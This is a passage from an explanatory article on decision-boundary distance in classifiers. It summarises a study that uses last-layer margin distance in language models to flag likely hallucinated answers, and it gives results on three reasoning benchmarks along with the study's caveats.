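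In fully connected networks, the pattern changed with the dataset and optimiser. On Fashion-MNIST, the amount of boundary around the training images kept falling as dropout increased, even after accuracy had peaked. Accuracy was highest instead when the amount of boundary between classes was greatest. Someone who didn't know the test accuracy could not tell which turning point to look for.

This measure still depends on distance because it estimates how many points have a margin below ε. But it combines crossings in all directions, so a crossing along a useful feature counts as much as one along a direction where the data do not vary.

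### Distance in the last layer of a language model

Language models are also classifiers, because at each step they choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Their input is a sequence of tokens too, so researchers can't shift a prompt by 0.1 in some direction. They can instead measure distance in a hidden layer, where the model represents the text as a list of numbers.

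Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use the activations z just before the last layer. That layer is linear and gives each token v the score w_v·z + b_v. If ĉ is the highest-scoring token, the distance at which another token c catches up is

|(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

This is the formula given at the beginning for a linear classifier. It gives only a lower bound on the distance to the region where the model would output c, because a third token may score higher at the point where the scores of c and ĉ are equal. The bound is exact for the token for which the formula gives the smallest value. The margin is therefore easy to compute here, unlike in the input space of an image network.

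Liu and colleagues average this distance over the k highest-scoring alternatives, then divide by how far z is from an estimate of the average activations. They average this ratio over all tokens in the answer and flag answers with a low average as likely hallucinations, a term they use for any incorrect answer.

The table shows how well the method separates correct from incorrect answers to questions that require reasoning. The first number in each cell is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50. The second number is the best result among the other methods tested, ten for the first two models and three for the last.

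| Model | Common sense (CSQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra (AQuA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2 / 66.0 | 76.4 / 74.3 | 76.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.5 / 68.0 | 77.2 / 76.2 | 78.2 / 74.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 65.7 / 59.4 | 80.6 / 76.9 | 65.4 / 58.2 |

The last-layer distance was the better predictor in all nine comparisons, and computing it slowed Llama-3.2-3B by only about 2%. But some of its advantages were small, and the algebra set has only 254 questions, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also report that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

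The method's success may not depend on the boundary itself. Liu and colleagues also tested a score that measures how closely the direction of z matches that of the chosen token's weights, ignoring all other tokens. This score usually did slightly worse than distance, but slightly better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (68.2 compared with 67.8). Both scores may therefore mainly reflect how confident the model is.

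A short last-layer distance means that two tokens are nearly tied, but it does not identify which part of the prompt caused the near-tie. Moving z to the boundary may also give activations that no prompt can produce. To connect this distance to features, researchers would have to determine what individual directions in the layer represent and measure the distance along each one.
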